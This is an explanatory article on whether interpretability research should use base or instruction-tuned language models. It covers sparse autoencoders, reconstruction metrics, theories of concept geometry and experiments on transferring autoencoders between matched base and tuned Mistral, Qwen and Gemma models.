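# Base or instruction-tuned models for studying internal representations

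## What is being compared, and how representations are measured

Developers build a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers train the same weights further so that the model follows instructions and answers as an assistant. This produces a tuned model, which they usually label "instruct", "chat" or "IT".

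Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, have to choose between base and instruction-tuned versions. The choice would matter little if post-training taught only format and style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) describes this as an influential view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and learns afterwards how to present it. If the hypothesis is right, a map of concepts made from the base model should still be accurate for the tuned one. The result of testing this depends on what a researcher compares and which measure they use.

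Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In later stages, such as direct preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines both a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning and one that has gone through every stage. A base model and the tuned model its developer made from it form a matched pair. The two normally have the same layers and vector sizes, so a researcher can take a vector from one and use it in the other. Some tuned models have no available base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares several matched pairs but has none for Phi-4, because Microsoft withheld the base version over safety concerns. Base models may also have been trained on dialogue. *Feature Drift* (Galichin,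 Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pretraining text of the Qwen base models included a substantial amount of conversation.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A transformer holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token at every layer. Each layer reads the list and updates it by adding its own output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and its list is 4,096 numbers long, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of interpretability tools for the Qwen models.

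In a toy model, the stream holds three numbers. At the last token of a sentence, the stream enters a layer as (1, 2, 0). The attention part of the layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds (0, 1, 1). The feed-forward part, or MLP, then adds (1, −1, 0). The stream leaves the layer as (2, 2, 1), which is the activation at this layer and token.

Suppose a researcher feeds the toy model many true statements and many false ones. The activations average (1, 4, 5) on the true statements and (1, 1, 1) on the false ones. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (0, 3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives a truth direction of length 1, (0, 0.6, 0.8). This method, which Du and colleagues use, is called the difference of means. The researcher can then score any activation along the direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products.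 The average true statement scores 6.4 and the average false one 1.4. The activation (2, 2, 1) scores 2.0, much closer to the false average.

For two directions of length 1, the same sum gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If the tuned partner of the toy model had the truth direction (0, 0.8, 0.6), the cosine would be 0.96. In a real model, even a low cosine can be far from what chance would produce. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) placed 32,768 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, and the most similar pair had a cosine of only 0.09. Real activations do not fill their space evenly, so this baseline is lenient.

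### Sparse autoencoders

The difference of means needs labelled examples, so it finds only directions that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a whole dictionary of directions without labels. The motivating idea, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, is that a model represents far more concepts than its stream has dimensions, each as a direction, with only a few active on any one input. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

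$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is an activation of $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ strengths, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps the $K$ largest; in a JumpReLU SAE it zeroes everything below a learned threshold. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one direction of the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the active columns, weighted by their strengths, to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, while the penalty or the cut-off in $\sigma$ keeps the number of active entries small.

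Suppose the toy dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), with both biases at zero. For the activation (2, 2, 1), the encoder gives each of these entries a strength of 2 and leaves the others at zero. The reconstruction is (2, 1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 1.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls a dictionary entry a "latent" and reserves "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, whereas He and colleagues use "feature" for the dictionary entry. The first usage is better for comparing models, because a tuned model may well represent something for which a dictionary learned on the base model has no latent.

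### L0, unexplained variance and loss recovered

Sparsity is the average number of active latents per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

In the toy case it is 2. Accuracy of reconstruction has a standard measure too, the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$FVU = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation over the dataset. An FVU of 0 is perfect; an SAE that always output the mean would get 1.

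Small differences in the denominator change FVU. He and colleagues divide by $\|x\|^2$ when they report explained variance, so they do not subtract the mean. If the average squared error is 1, the variance is 8 and the mean has a squared length of 8, then FVU is 12.5 percent, but without subtracting the mean the unexplained share is only 6.25 percent. The choice of tokens also matters because the formula squares everything, so an activation a hundred times longer than its neighbours counts ten thousand times as much. Lieberum and colleagues mask the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists similar exclusions for other public suites, and adds that Qwen-Scope filters out activations with large norms at a threshold it does not specify. FVU values from a base and a tuned model are comparable only if both were computed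 with the same denominator and the same token exclusions.

FVU takes no account of whether an error matters to the model. To measure that, a researcher puts $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and records its prediction loss, the cross-entropy $CE$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{clean}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{clean}}$$

$CE_{clean}$ is the loss of the untouched model, and $CE_{zero}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If the clean loss is 2.0, the zeroed loss is 10.0 and the loss with the SAE in place is 2.4, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the difference between the clean and zeroed losses. If the loss with the SAE is 2.8, twice as large an increase, it still recovers 90 percent. These percentages are high because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good in comparison. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues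 (2024) report this measure in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* but call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The plain increase in loss, 0.4 in the first case, avoids this problem, and the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams report it.

All these scores describe the whole vector. If the dictionary entirely misses a direction that carries one percent of the variance, FVU rises by only 0.01, even if that direction controls whether the model refuses a request. Measures that treat the activations as a single cloud of points have the same limitation, including effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the cloud spreads.

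### What else changes when the model changes

Replacing a base model with its instruction-tuned version changes the weights. It often changes the kind of input text too, because researchers tend to run base models on web pages and books and tuned models on conversations.

The chat template uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin and end, and a base model has had little or no training on them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B answered chat-formatted prompts with gibberish, so the experimenters gave it plain prompts and kept the template for the tuned version. They acknowledge that this mixes the effect of post-training with the handling of the template, and they suggest a cleaner design, which they did not run, of showing the base model a few worked examples in a matching instruction format.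 Galichin and colleagues needed activations from just before the reply in both models, so they used the last template token in the tuned model and the line break after the bare instruction in the base model. That is a sensible substitute, though the two positions hold different tokens. The wording of the prompt can also differ between the two models. To control for this, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds a condition in which the tuned model keeps its template but gets the same pronoun-free phrasing as the base model, so the comparison holds phrasing constant while weights and template still change together.

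Who wrote the text is easier to overlook. Researchers collect activations both when a model reads a conversation that somebody else wrote and when it writes the reply itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) treats the base model as a passive observer of outside text and contrasts it with a tuned model whose outputs become its own later inputs. The term "chat data" covers both cases. He and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 4,000 chat histories from a public collection, none of which it had written. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from public collections and had the Gemma models generate the responses.

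The grid below illustrates the problem with invented FVU scores for one SAE trained on a base model's activations on pretraining text.

| | Pretraining text | Chat text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Tuned model | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells alone show that FVU rises by 0.14, but not how much of the rise comes from the weights. The other cells show that the effect of the weights depends on the text. The new weights add 0.02 on pretraining text and 0.08 on chat text. Changing only the text, in the base model, adds 0.06, and a further 0.06 appears only when weights and text change together. Claims about what post-training did to the representations therefore need to specify the text.

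Galichin and colleagues built their reconstruction test around this grid and filled three of its four cells, leaving out the tuned model on pretraining text. They can therefore separate the effect of text in the base model from the effect of weights on chat text, but they cannot tell how the weights affect reconstruction on ordinary prose. Adding the template and authorship as yes-or-no factors turns the four cells into sixteen, some of which are hard to fill because a base model can make little use of the template.

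An SAE learns its dictionary from one model and one body of text. He et al. name three things that can differ in a transfer test: the language model, the SAE's training data and the evaluation task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trains an SAE on the GPT-4o base model with pretraining documents, then applies it to chats in post-trained versions. This is reasonable for finding interpretable latents, but as a measurement of post-training it would change the model and the text at the same time.

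### Three different questions about sameness

Whether the two models represent something in the same way can mean at least three things. One is whether the same directions exist in both. A researcher can compare directions by cosine similarity or train a crosscoder, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes as a shared dictionary of concepts learned from both models.

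Two models that share directions may still activate them on different inputs, and checking this requires running both models on identical tokens. Galichin and colleagues call a change in when, or how strongly, existing features are active "feature drift". Under feature drift, the base model's dictionary can still work for the tuned model, even though the features are active on different inputs.

Only an intervention can show whether a direction has the same effect on output in both models. The researcher adds the direction to the activation, or removes it, and checks how the answer changes. Du and colleagues compute the cosine between the two models' truth directions, then test separately whether a direction from one model works as an intervention in the other. Laubrock makes a related distinction between what a model represents, which a simple classifier trained on the activations can detect,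 and how the model turns that information into an answer.

In the toy model, adding the same direction can affect the two partners' outputs differently, even if their activations are identical on every sentence. Suppose both have the truth direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the later layers of the base model compute the log-odds of answering "true" as a weighted sum of the activation's components, with weights (0, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the truth direction once then raises the log-odds by 1. If post-training has changed those weights to (0, 0.8, −0.6), adding the same direction changes the log-odds by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A low FVU for a transferred SAE is therefore evidence about the existence of directions, but it gives little evidence about when they are active and none about the effect of any particular one.

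### Reasons for choosing one model or the other

Much of the case for base models is practical. Most of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, all of those in Llama Scope and those for six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope come from base models, and Kissane and colleagues note that training a new suite after each round of fine-tuning may be prohibitively expensive. This argument is weaker for the Gemma 3 family, because McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries for both the base and tuned models. Researchers also need a base model to see whether a mechanism was present before post-training. However, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) justifies using tuned Qwen3 models because they are closer to what people actually deploy. Tuned models are also needed to explain behaviours that post-training is meant to produce, such as refusing harmful requests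 and keeping to the role of an assistant. Where a developer releases only the tuned model, as with Phi-4, researchers have to use that one.

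## Concept directions derived from next-token prediction

Another argument for base models comes from theory. Several researchers have derived the geometry of concepts from next-token prediction, the one task that a base model learns. Some start from the formula that turns a model's last activation into probabilities, and others start from the statistics of the text that the model learns to predict. Both derivations give reason to expect orderly concept geometry in a base model, but they differ on whether a tuned model should have it too.

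### From the softmax to an inner product

For a text $x$, the final layer of a language model produces a vector $\lambda(x)$ at the last token. The model also stores an "unembedding" vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The softmax combines the two into a probability for each possible next token:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y'))}$$

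The sum at the bottom cancels when one compares two tokens, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are simply $\lambda(x)^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build their theory on this formula. They define a concept as anything about the output that can vary in isolation, such as male or female, English or French. A concept has a direction if differences such as queen − king and woman − man all point the same way. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values exists. Sex and language are causally separable because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

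In a toy model with two dimensions, king is at (0, 0), queen at (2, 0), roi at (2, 2) and reine at (4, 2). The sex direction is (2, 0) and the language direction is (2, 2), and their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Adding (2, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of queen over king by 4, as intended. It also raises the log-odds of roi over king by 4, so the model becomes more likely to switch to French.

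The angle of 45 degrees has no meaning in itself. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$, the angles between token vectors can change, but the products $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, and therefore the probabilities, stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product. Park and colleagues choose one by requiring that causally separable concepts be orthogonal, and they call it a causal inner product.

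An inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal can be written as $\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top Mv$. Let the columns of a matrix $G$ be the directions of as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, each scaled to length 1 under $M$. Because these directions are orthogonal and have length 1, $G^\top MG=I$, so $M^{-1}=GG^\top$. The theory also implies that the vector to add to a context to change concept $W$ is $M\bar\gamma_W$, where $\bar\gamma_W$ is the concept's direction among the tokens.

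The next step is an assumption about words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary: learning that such a word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The scores of a random word on two separable concepts are then uncorrelated, which makes $G^\top M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,MG$ diagonal. Together with $M^{-1}=GG^\top$ this gives

$$G^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}G=D$$

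for some diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing $D$. They set it to the identity, and the causal inner product becomes

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v$$

This is the same as "whitening" the token vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then using the ordinary dot product.

In the toy model, the covariance of the four words has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The causal inner product of (2, 0) and (2, 2) is 0, as it should be. The vector to add for sex is now (2, −2). It still raises queen relative to king by 4, and it does not change roi relative to king.

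Park and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them from a standard collection of word analogies. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then checked whether the left-out pair aligned with it better than 100,000 random pairs did. The left-out pairs did so for every concept except "thing to part". Most concept directions were also nearly orthogonal to each other under the causal inner product. Most of the exceptions made sense, such as groups of related verb forms, or capitalisation with several of the language pairs (German capitalises all its nouns). When they added the male-to-female vector to the context "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

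### Hierarchies and categories

Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural word pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to these concepts. It requires that adding the "animal" vector make animals more probable without changing the odds between any two animals. In whitened coordinates, where $g(y)$ is the vector of token $y$, adding $\bar\ell$ changes the log-odds of $y_1$ over $y_0$ by $\bar\ell^\top(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word must share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The difference between the two values determines the vector's length, so concepts can be added and subtracted as vectors.

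Orthogonality between levels of a hierarchy follows with little further argument. The mammal vector minus the bird vector represents the contrast between the two concepts. Adding the animal vector must not shift that contrast, so the animal vector is orthogonal to this difference. By a similar argument, the animal vector is orthogonal to mammal − animal, the part of "mammal" that goes beyond being an animal.

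In a two-dimensional example, all mammal words are at (2, 2), all bird words at (2, −2) and all plant words at (0, 0). The animal vector is (2, 0), the mammal vector (2, 2) and the bird vector (2, −2). Adding the animal vector to a context raises the score of every mammal and bird word by 4 and does not change the plant scores. Adding the mammal vector raises only the mammal scores, by 8. Mammal − animal is (0, 2) and mammal − bird is (0, 4), and both are at right angles to the animal vector.

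By the same reasoning, the vectors for $k$ categories form a simplex, the shape with $k$ corners that spans $k-1$ dimensions. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no direction along that line could raise the probability of fish without changing the ratio of mammal to bird probability. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, and four categories must form a tetrahedron. The proof assumes that, for any distribution over the categories, some context produces it.

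To test this, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. They kept the entries that covered at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70 percent of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which members of a class have similar values. They then projected the remaining 30 percent onto the vector. Under the theory, members should project to 1 and other words to 0. The held-out words came out near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the held-out words fell to about 0. The angles between levels of the hierarchy were also close to 90 degrees. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely similar.

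The descriptions of these models fit base versions. Park and colleagues describe LLaMA-2 as trained on a language-modelling objective and Gemma-2B as pretrained on three trillion tokens, and LLaMA-3-8B has no "instruct" label.

### How much of the orthogonality is automatic

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality and the polytopes (shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra) would appear in almost any space with as many dimensions as Gemma-2B's 2,048. They reproduced both with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

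A simplified calculation, with plain averages in place of Park's estimator, shows why. Suppose four animal words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, roughly as random vectors would be in 2,048 dimensions. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If the first two words are mammals, their average is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference, mammal − animal, is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the animal average is exactly zero. The right angle comes from the mammals being a subset of the animals, since the vectors were chosen without regard to meaning. Random vectors also form simplices easily, because a handful of them in a large space will almost never lie on a line or in a plane.

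As a control, Park and colleagues replace a concept's parent and grandparent with random ones and find that the right angles disappear. This does not answer the objection, because random parents break the nesting of the word sets, so the right angles would disappear for meaningless vectors too. The test on held-out words is better evidence. An "animal" vector estimated from some animal words picks out other animal words, but not when the token vectors are shuffled. Gemma-2B evidently does represent a large share of WordNet's categories as shared directions. The right angles between those directions are weak evidence for the theory, and finding them in both a base and a tuned model would be weak evidence that the models are similar.

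### Shapes that come from the training text

Other researchers explain concept geometry by the company words keep. Their starting point is word2vec, an older and much simpler kind of model that gives each word one vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, such a model approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of

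$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

with each eigenvector scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. The entry is positive for words that occur together more often than chance would have it.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use this to explain why language models represent the months in a circle. They observe that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. A matrix with that symmetry has sine and cosine waves as its eigenvectors, and plotting a sine against a cosine of the same frequency traces a circle.

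The four seasons give a small example. Suppose the entry of $M^\star$ is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. One eigenvector is constant across the seasons, and subtracting the mean removes it. Two more, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), share the eigenvalue 3. Scaling them to length 1 and multiplying by √3 puts spring at (1.22, 0), summer at (0, 1.22), autumn at (−1.22, 0) and winter at (0, −1.22), four evenly spaced points on a circle. The last eigenvector has eigenvalue 1 and adds a smaller third coordinate that separates spring and autumn from summer and winter.

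For months the measured co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, the wave that completes $n$ cycles then has amplitude

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly the co-occurrence decays. The slowest wave is the largest, and so the circle dominates. Historical years do not wrap round, and for them the same approach gives an open, rippled curve from which a linear probe can read off the date. Number lines fall under this case too. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of large language models.

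They also removed every sentence in which two months occur together. The circle still appeared in word vectors of moderate dimension. Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the time of year, so the seasonal pattern in the statistics does not depend on the month names. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the approach from circles to other symmetries. Among other results, it derives a spherical arrangement of stars and planets that earlier work had found in language models.

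Word co-occurrence can also explain how language models represent hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured how co-occurrence changes with distance in the WordNet tree. In their example of organisms, the fitted curve drops to about 29 percent of its previous value with each step along the tree. They prove that when co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the leading eigenvectors split the tree into broad categories first, then into finer ones.

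Suppose a co-occurrence matrix covers only flower, tree, bird and fish, with an entry of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for two plants or two animals, and 0.2 for a plant and an animal. The eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. The eigenvector (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flower from tree, has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad split has the larger eigenvalue because words in the same category occur together more often than words in different categories. Nava and Wyart found this ordering in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. They conclude that the near-orthogonality in Park's work may be a by-product of word statistics rather than the result of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

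A third group of derivations starts from the training loss. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) traces these to "neural collapse", the finding that image classifiers and similar networks end up with their classes at the corners of a simplex. Later work treats next-token prediction as a softer form of classification, in which several next words can be right, and derives a similar geometry.

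### Which parts need a base model

The softmax argument does not require a base model. A tuned model computes its probabilities with the same formula, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the causal inner product for autoregressive language models in general. The assumption about random words concerns the vocabulary, since Park and colleagues draw the words uniformly from the token list rather than from running text. The premise behind the simplices, that every distribution over the categories can be produced by some context, could fail in a tuned model if post-training makes a category nearly impossible to elicit. Whether the premise holds depends on the individual model's behaviour, and it could fail in a base model too.

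The WordNet test uses only the unembedding matrix, even for its interventions, because the change in log-odds is the same in every context. A researcher could therefore run it on both models in a matched pair without any prompts, which avoids the problem of the chat template. But it would detect only changes to that matrix. If post-training left the matrix almost untouched and rearranged everything before it, the two models would get nearly the same score.

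The theory also implies that comparing directions by cosine can mislead. In principle, a tuned model could have every vector transformed by some matrix $A$ and still give exactly the same probabilities as its base model, yet the cosine between their "truth" directions might be low. Matched models share their starting weights, so such a transformation is unlikely, but the cosine still depends on the choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) generalises this point by treating the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Whitening the unembedding matrix settles the choice of inner product only for the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and most comparisons of base and tuned models use directions from earlier layers.

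The argument from text statistics depends much more on using a base model. It assumes that the vectors fit the co-occurrences in some body of text, and pretraining produces that fit. The assumption still roughly holds under supervised fine-tuning, because the model still learns to predict text, though the text is now example dialogues. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward some replies over others, so there is no longer a corpus whose statistics the model should match. The tuned model inherits the base model's weights, so the circle of months may well survive, but the theory doesn't estimate how far later training would move it. The experiment with the deleted sentences is mildly encouraging, but it changed the text for a model trained from scratch rather than training a finished model further. The proofs cover word2vec-style models, so applying them to any large language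 model, base or tuned, depends on the observed match.

None of the experiments above compares a base model with its tuned version, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. A simple test of the statistical theory would be to collect activations for the twelve months from both models on identical plain text and measure which set lies closer to the circle the theory predicts from the pretraining corpus. Without such a result, the theory is a good reason to look for corpus-driven geometry in a base model first, but it doesn't justify assuming that the tuned model has lost it.

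## Moving sparse autoencoders from base to tuned models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer a direct test of how much of a base model's concept geometry survives post-training. A researcher trains an SAE on the base model, runs it on the tuned model's activations and measures how well it reconstructs them. Good reconstruction would mean that the tuned model's activations still consist largely of directions in the base model's dictionary.

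Four interpretability researchers published the first systematic test of this kind in July 2024. They trained one SAE on each of six models, the base and tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. They trained each SAE on the residual stream at a middle layer, which was layer 16 in Mistral, 13 in Qwen and 9 in Gemma. The Mistral SAEs had about 131,000 latents and the others had 32,768. The training text for all six SAEs came from the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models.

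The experimenters then ran each SAE on both its own model and the other model in the pair, using 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile and no chat template. This comparison therefore changes the model's weights but keeps the text the same. They left out activation vectors of unusual length, which made up less than one percent of the total but had a large effect on the results.

### Mistral-7B on ordinary text

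| SAE trained on | Run in | Active latents ($L_0$) | Clean loss | Loss with SAE | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Tuned | Tuned | 101 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Tuned | 126 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Tuned | Base | 72 | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

Replacing the activation with zeros raised the loss of either model to 10.37. For the base SAE in the tuned model, the loss recovered is therefore

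$$1-\frac{1.80-1.70}{10.37-1.70}=1-\frac{0.10}{8.67}=98.85\%$$

The tuned model's own SAE recovered 99.01 percent (the rounded losses in the table give 99.08). By this measure, an SAE not trained on the tuned model did almost as well. It did clearly worse on variance, leaving 39.1 percent unexplained, compared with 30.8 percent for the tuned model's own SAE.

The loss figures make both SAEs look better than they are, because the baseline is so weak. Its loss of 10.37 is the natural logarithm of 32,000, the number of tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, which is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. Mistral's layers have no constant terms, so layers that receive only zeros add only zeros, and the softmax turns the result into equal probabilities. The baseline therefore doesn't even reflect that some words are more common than others. Even a reconstruction that doubled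 the tuned model's loss, from 1.70 to 3.40, would recover about 80 percent of the gap between the baseline and the tuned model.

The raw increases in loss were also close, at 0.10 for the base SAE and 0.08 for the native one. However, the base SAE used 126 latents per token, compared with 101 for the native one. Extra latents normally improve a reconstruction, so the base SAE came close to the native one partly because its description was less sparse.

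Moving the tuned model's SAE to the base model worked less well. It raised the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE, and increased the unexplained variance from 31.9 to 47.4 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training only adds features and leaves the existing ones intact, because the tuned model's SAE should then cover the base model's features too. However, only 72 latents were active, compared with 95 for the base model's own SAE. Some of the poorer performance may therefore come from base-model activations that were too weak to activate the right latents, even if the SAE contained them.

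The Qwen pair does not show the same asymmetry. In tuned Qwen, replacing the native SAE with the base SAE reduced variance explained from 76.1 to 59.2 percent. In base Qwen, replacing the native SAE with the tuned SAE reduced it only from 74.4 to 69.9 percent. With one SAE per model, the direction of the asymmetry could be an accident of training, since SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds also differ.

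Loss and explained variance gave opposite rankings of the two SAEs on tuned Qwen. The base SAE raised the loss by 0.24 and the native SAE by 0.43, but the base SAE explained far less variance and used fewer latents. Post-training had made Qwen worse at predicting Pile text, raising its clean loss from 2.29 to 2.99. Perhaps the base SAE filtered out some of what post-training had added, which helped the model predict ordinary text.

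### Instructions and replies

People use tuned models for conversation, so the experimenters also tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The tuned models generated the replies by taking the most probable token at each step, and the experimenters inserted the SAEs only at the reply's token positions.

In Mistral, the native SAE raised the loss on replies from 0.16 to 0.46, and the base SAE raised it to 0.49. The clean loss is so low because the model is predicting tokens it generated itself. Both SAEs roughly tripled the loss, even though they scored above 97 percent on the "loss recovered" metric. The native SAE explained 54.4 percent of the variance and the base SAE 49.7 percent. In Qwen, the loss rose by 0.58 with the native SAE and by 0.69 with the base SAE.

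The two SAEs again performed similarly, but both were trained only on the Pile. In tuned Mistral, the native SAE's explained variance was 15 points lower on replies than on Pile text. The base SAE's was lower than the native SAE's by 8 points on Pile text and 5 on replies. Changing the text thus reduced explained variance more than changing which model's weights the SAE was trained on. The mismatch between training text and replies also weakens the comparison, because both SAEs could lack features that appear only in conversation, and they would then perform similarly because they failed on the same things.

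The results were stranger on the user's tokens, where inserting the base SAE left Mistral's loss unchanged and lowered Qwen's by 0.51, while Qwen's own SAE raised it by 2.35. Lieberum and colleagues later saw a base SAE reduce the loss on user prompts in Gemma 2 9B as well. They attribute this to post-training, which trains a model to write good replies but not to predict what a user will write. Loss on the user's tokens is therefore a poor guide to an SAE's quality.

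### Activations of unusual length

To identify outliers, the experimenters scaled the activations so that their average length was the square root of the stream's width, which is 64 for Mistral. They set aside every Mistral activation longer than 200. In the tuned model, these came from 0.22 percent of tokens. Just over half of those tokens were the marker that opens every text, and nearly all the others were line breaks.

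The outliers can also change position. In base Qwen, they occurred on 0.05 percent of tokens, all at the opening marker. Tuned Qwen had more than three times as many, and 71 percent of them were on other tokens among the first ten. Post-training had created extreme activations where the base model had none, so the base SAE could not have learned them.

With the outliers included, the mean squared error of the base SAE in tuned Mistral rose from 1,327 to 724,350. About one token in 460 accounted for more than 99 percent of that error. Variance explained fell from 60.9 to 32.2 percent in Mistral and from 59.2 to −160.2 percent in Qwen. These percentages are consistent with scoring each token separately and averaging the scores. The usual formula for fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) pools all tokens and would have shown an even steeper fall in Mistral.

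A small shift in an extreme activation is enough to cause such errors. Suppose an outlier is 100 times as long as a typical activation and nearly identical every time it occurs, so the SAE can learn it almost exactly. If post-training moves it by five percent of its length, the base SAE's reconstruction is off by five times the length of a typical activation. The squared error at that token is then 25 times the squared length of a typical activation.

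The damage also spreads, because later tokens draw information from earlier ones. With the outliers included, Qwen's loss rose by 0.70 instead of 0.24, while Mistral's rose by 0.14 instead of 0.10. Excluding outliers is reasonable when the question is whether two models share concept directions, since an opening marker carries no concept. But a researcher who wants to insert the SAE into a running model has to deal with them.

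### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

Removing the outliers did not make the SAEs transfer between the third pair of models. On Pile text, tuned Gemma's own SAE raised its loss by only 0.06, while the base SAE raised it by 6.99, from 3.13 to 10.12, and used 219 latents per token instead of 60. Transfer in the other direction was even worse, with the tuned model's SAE bringing the base model's loss to 98.30. Replacing the activations with zeros would have given a loss of 12.45, so the loss recovered was −832 percent. The description was also hardly sparse, since an average of 6,928 of the 32,768 latents were active at once.

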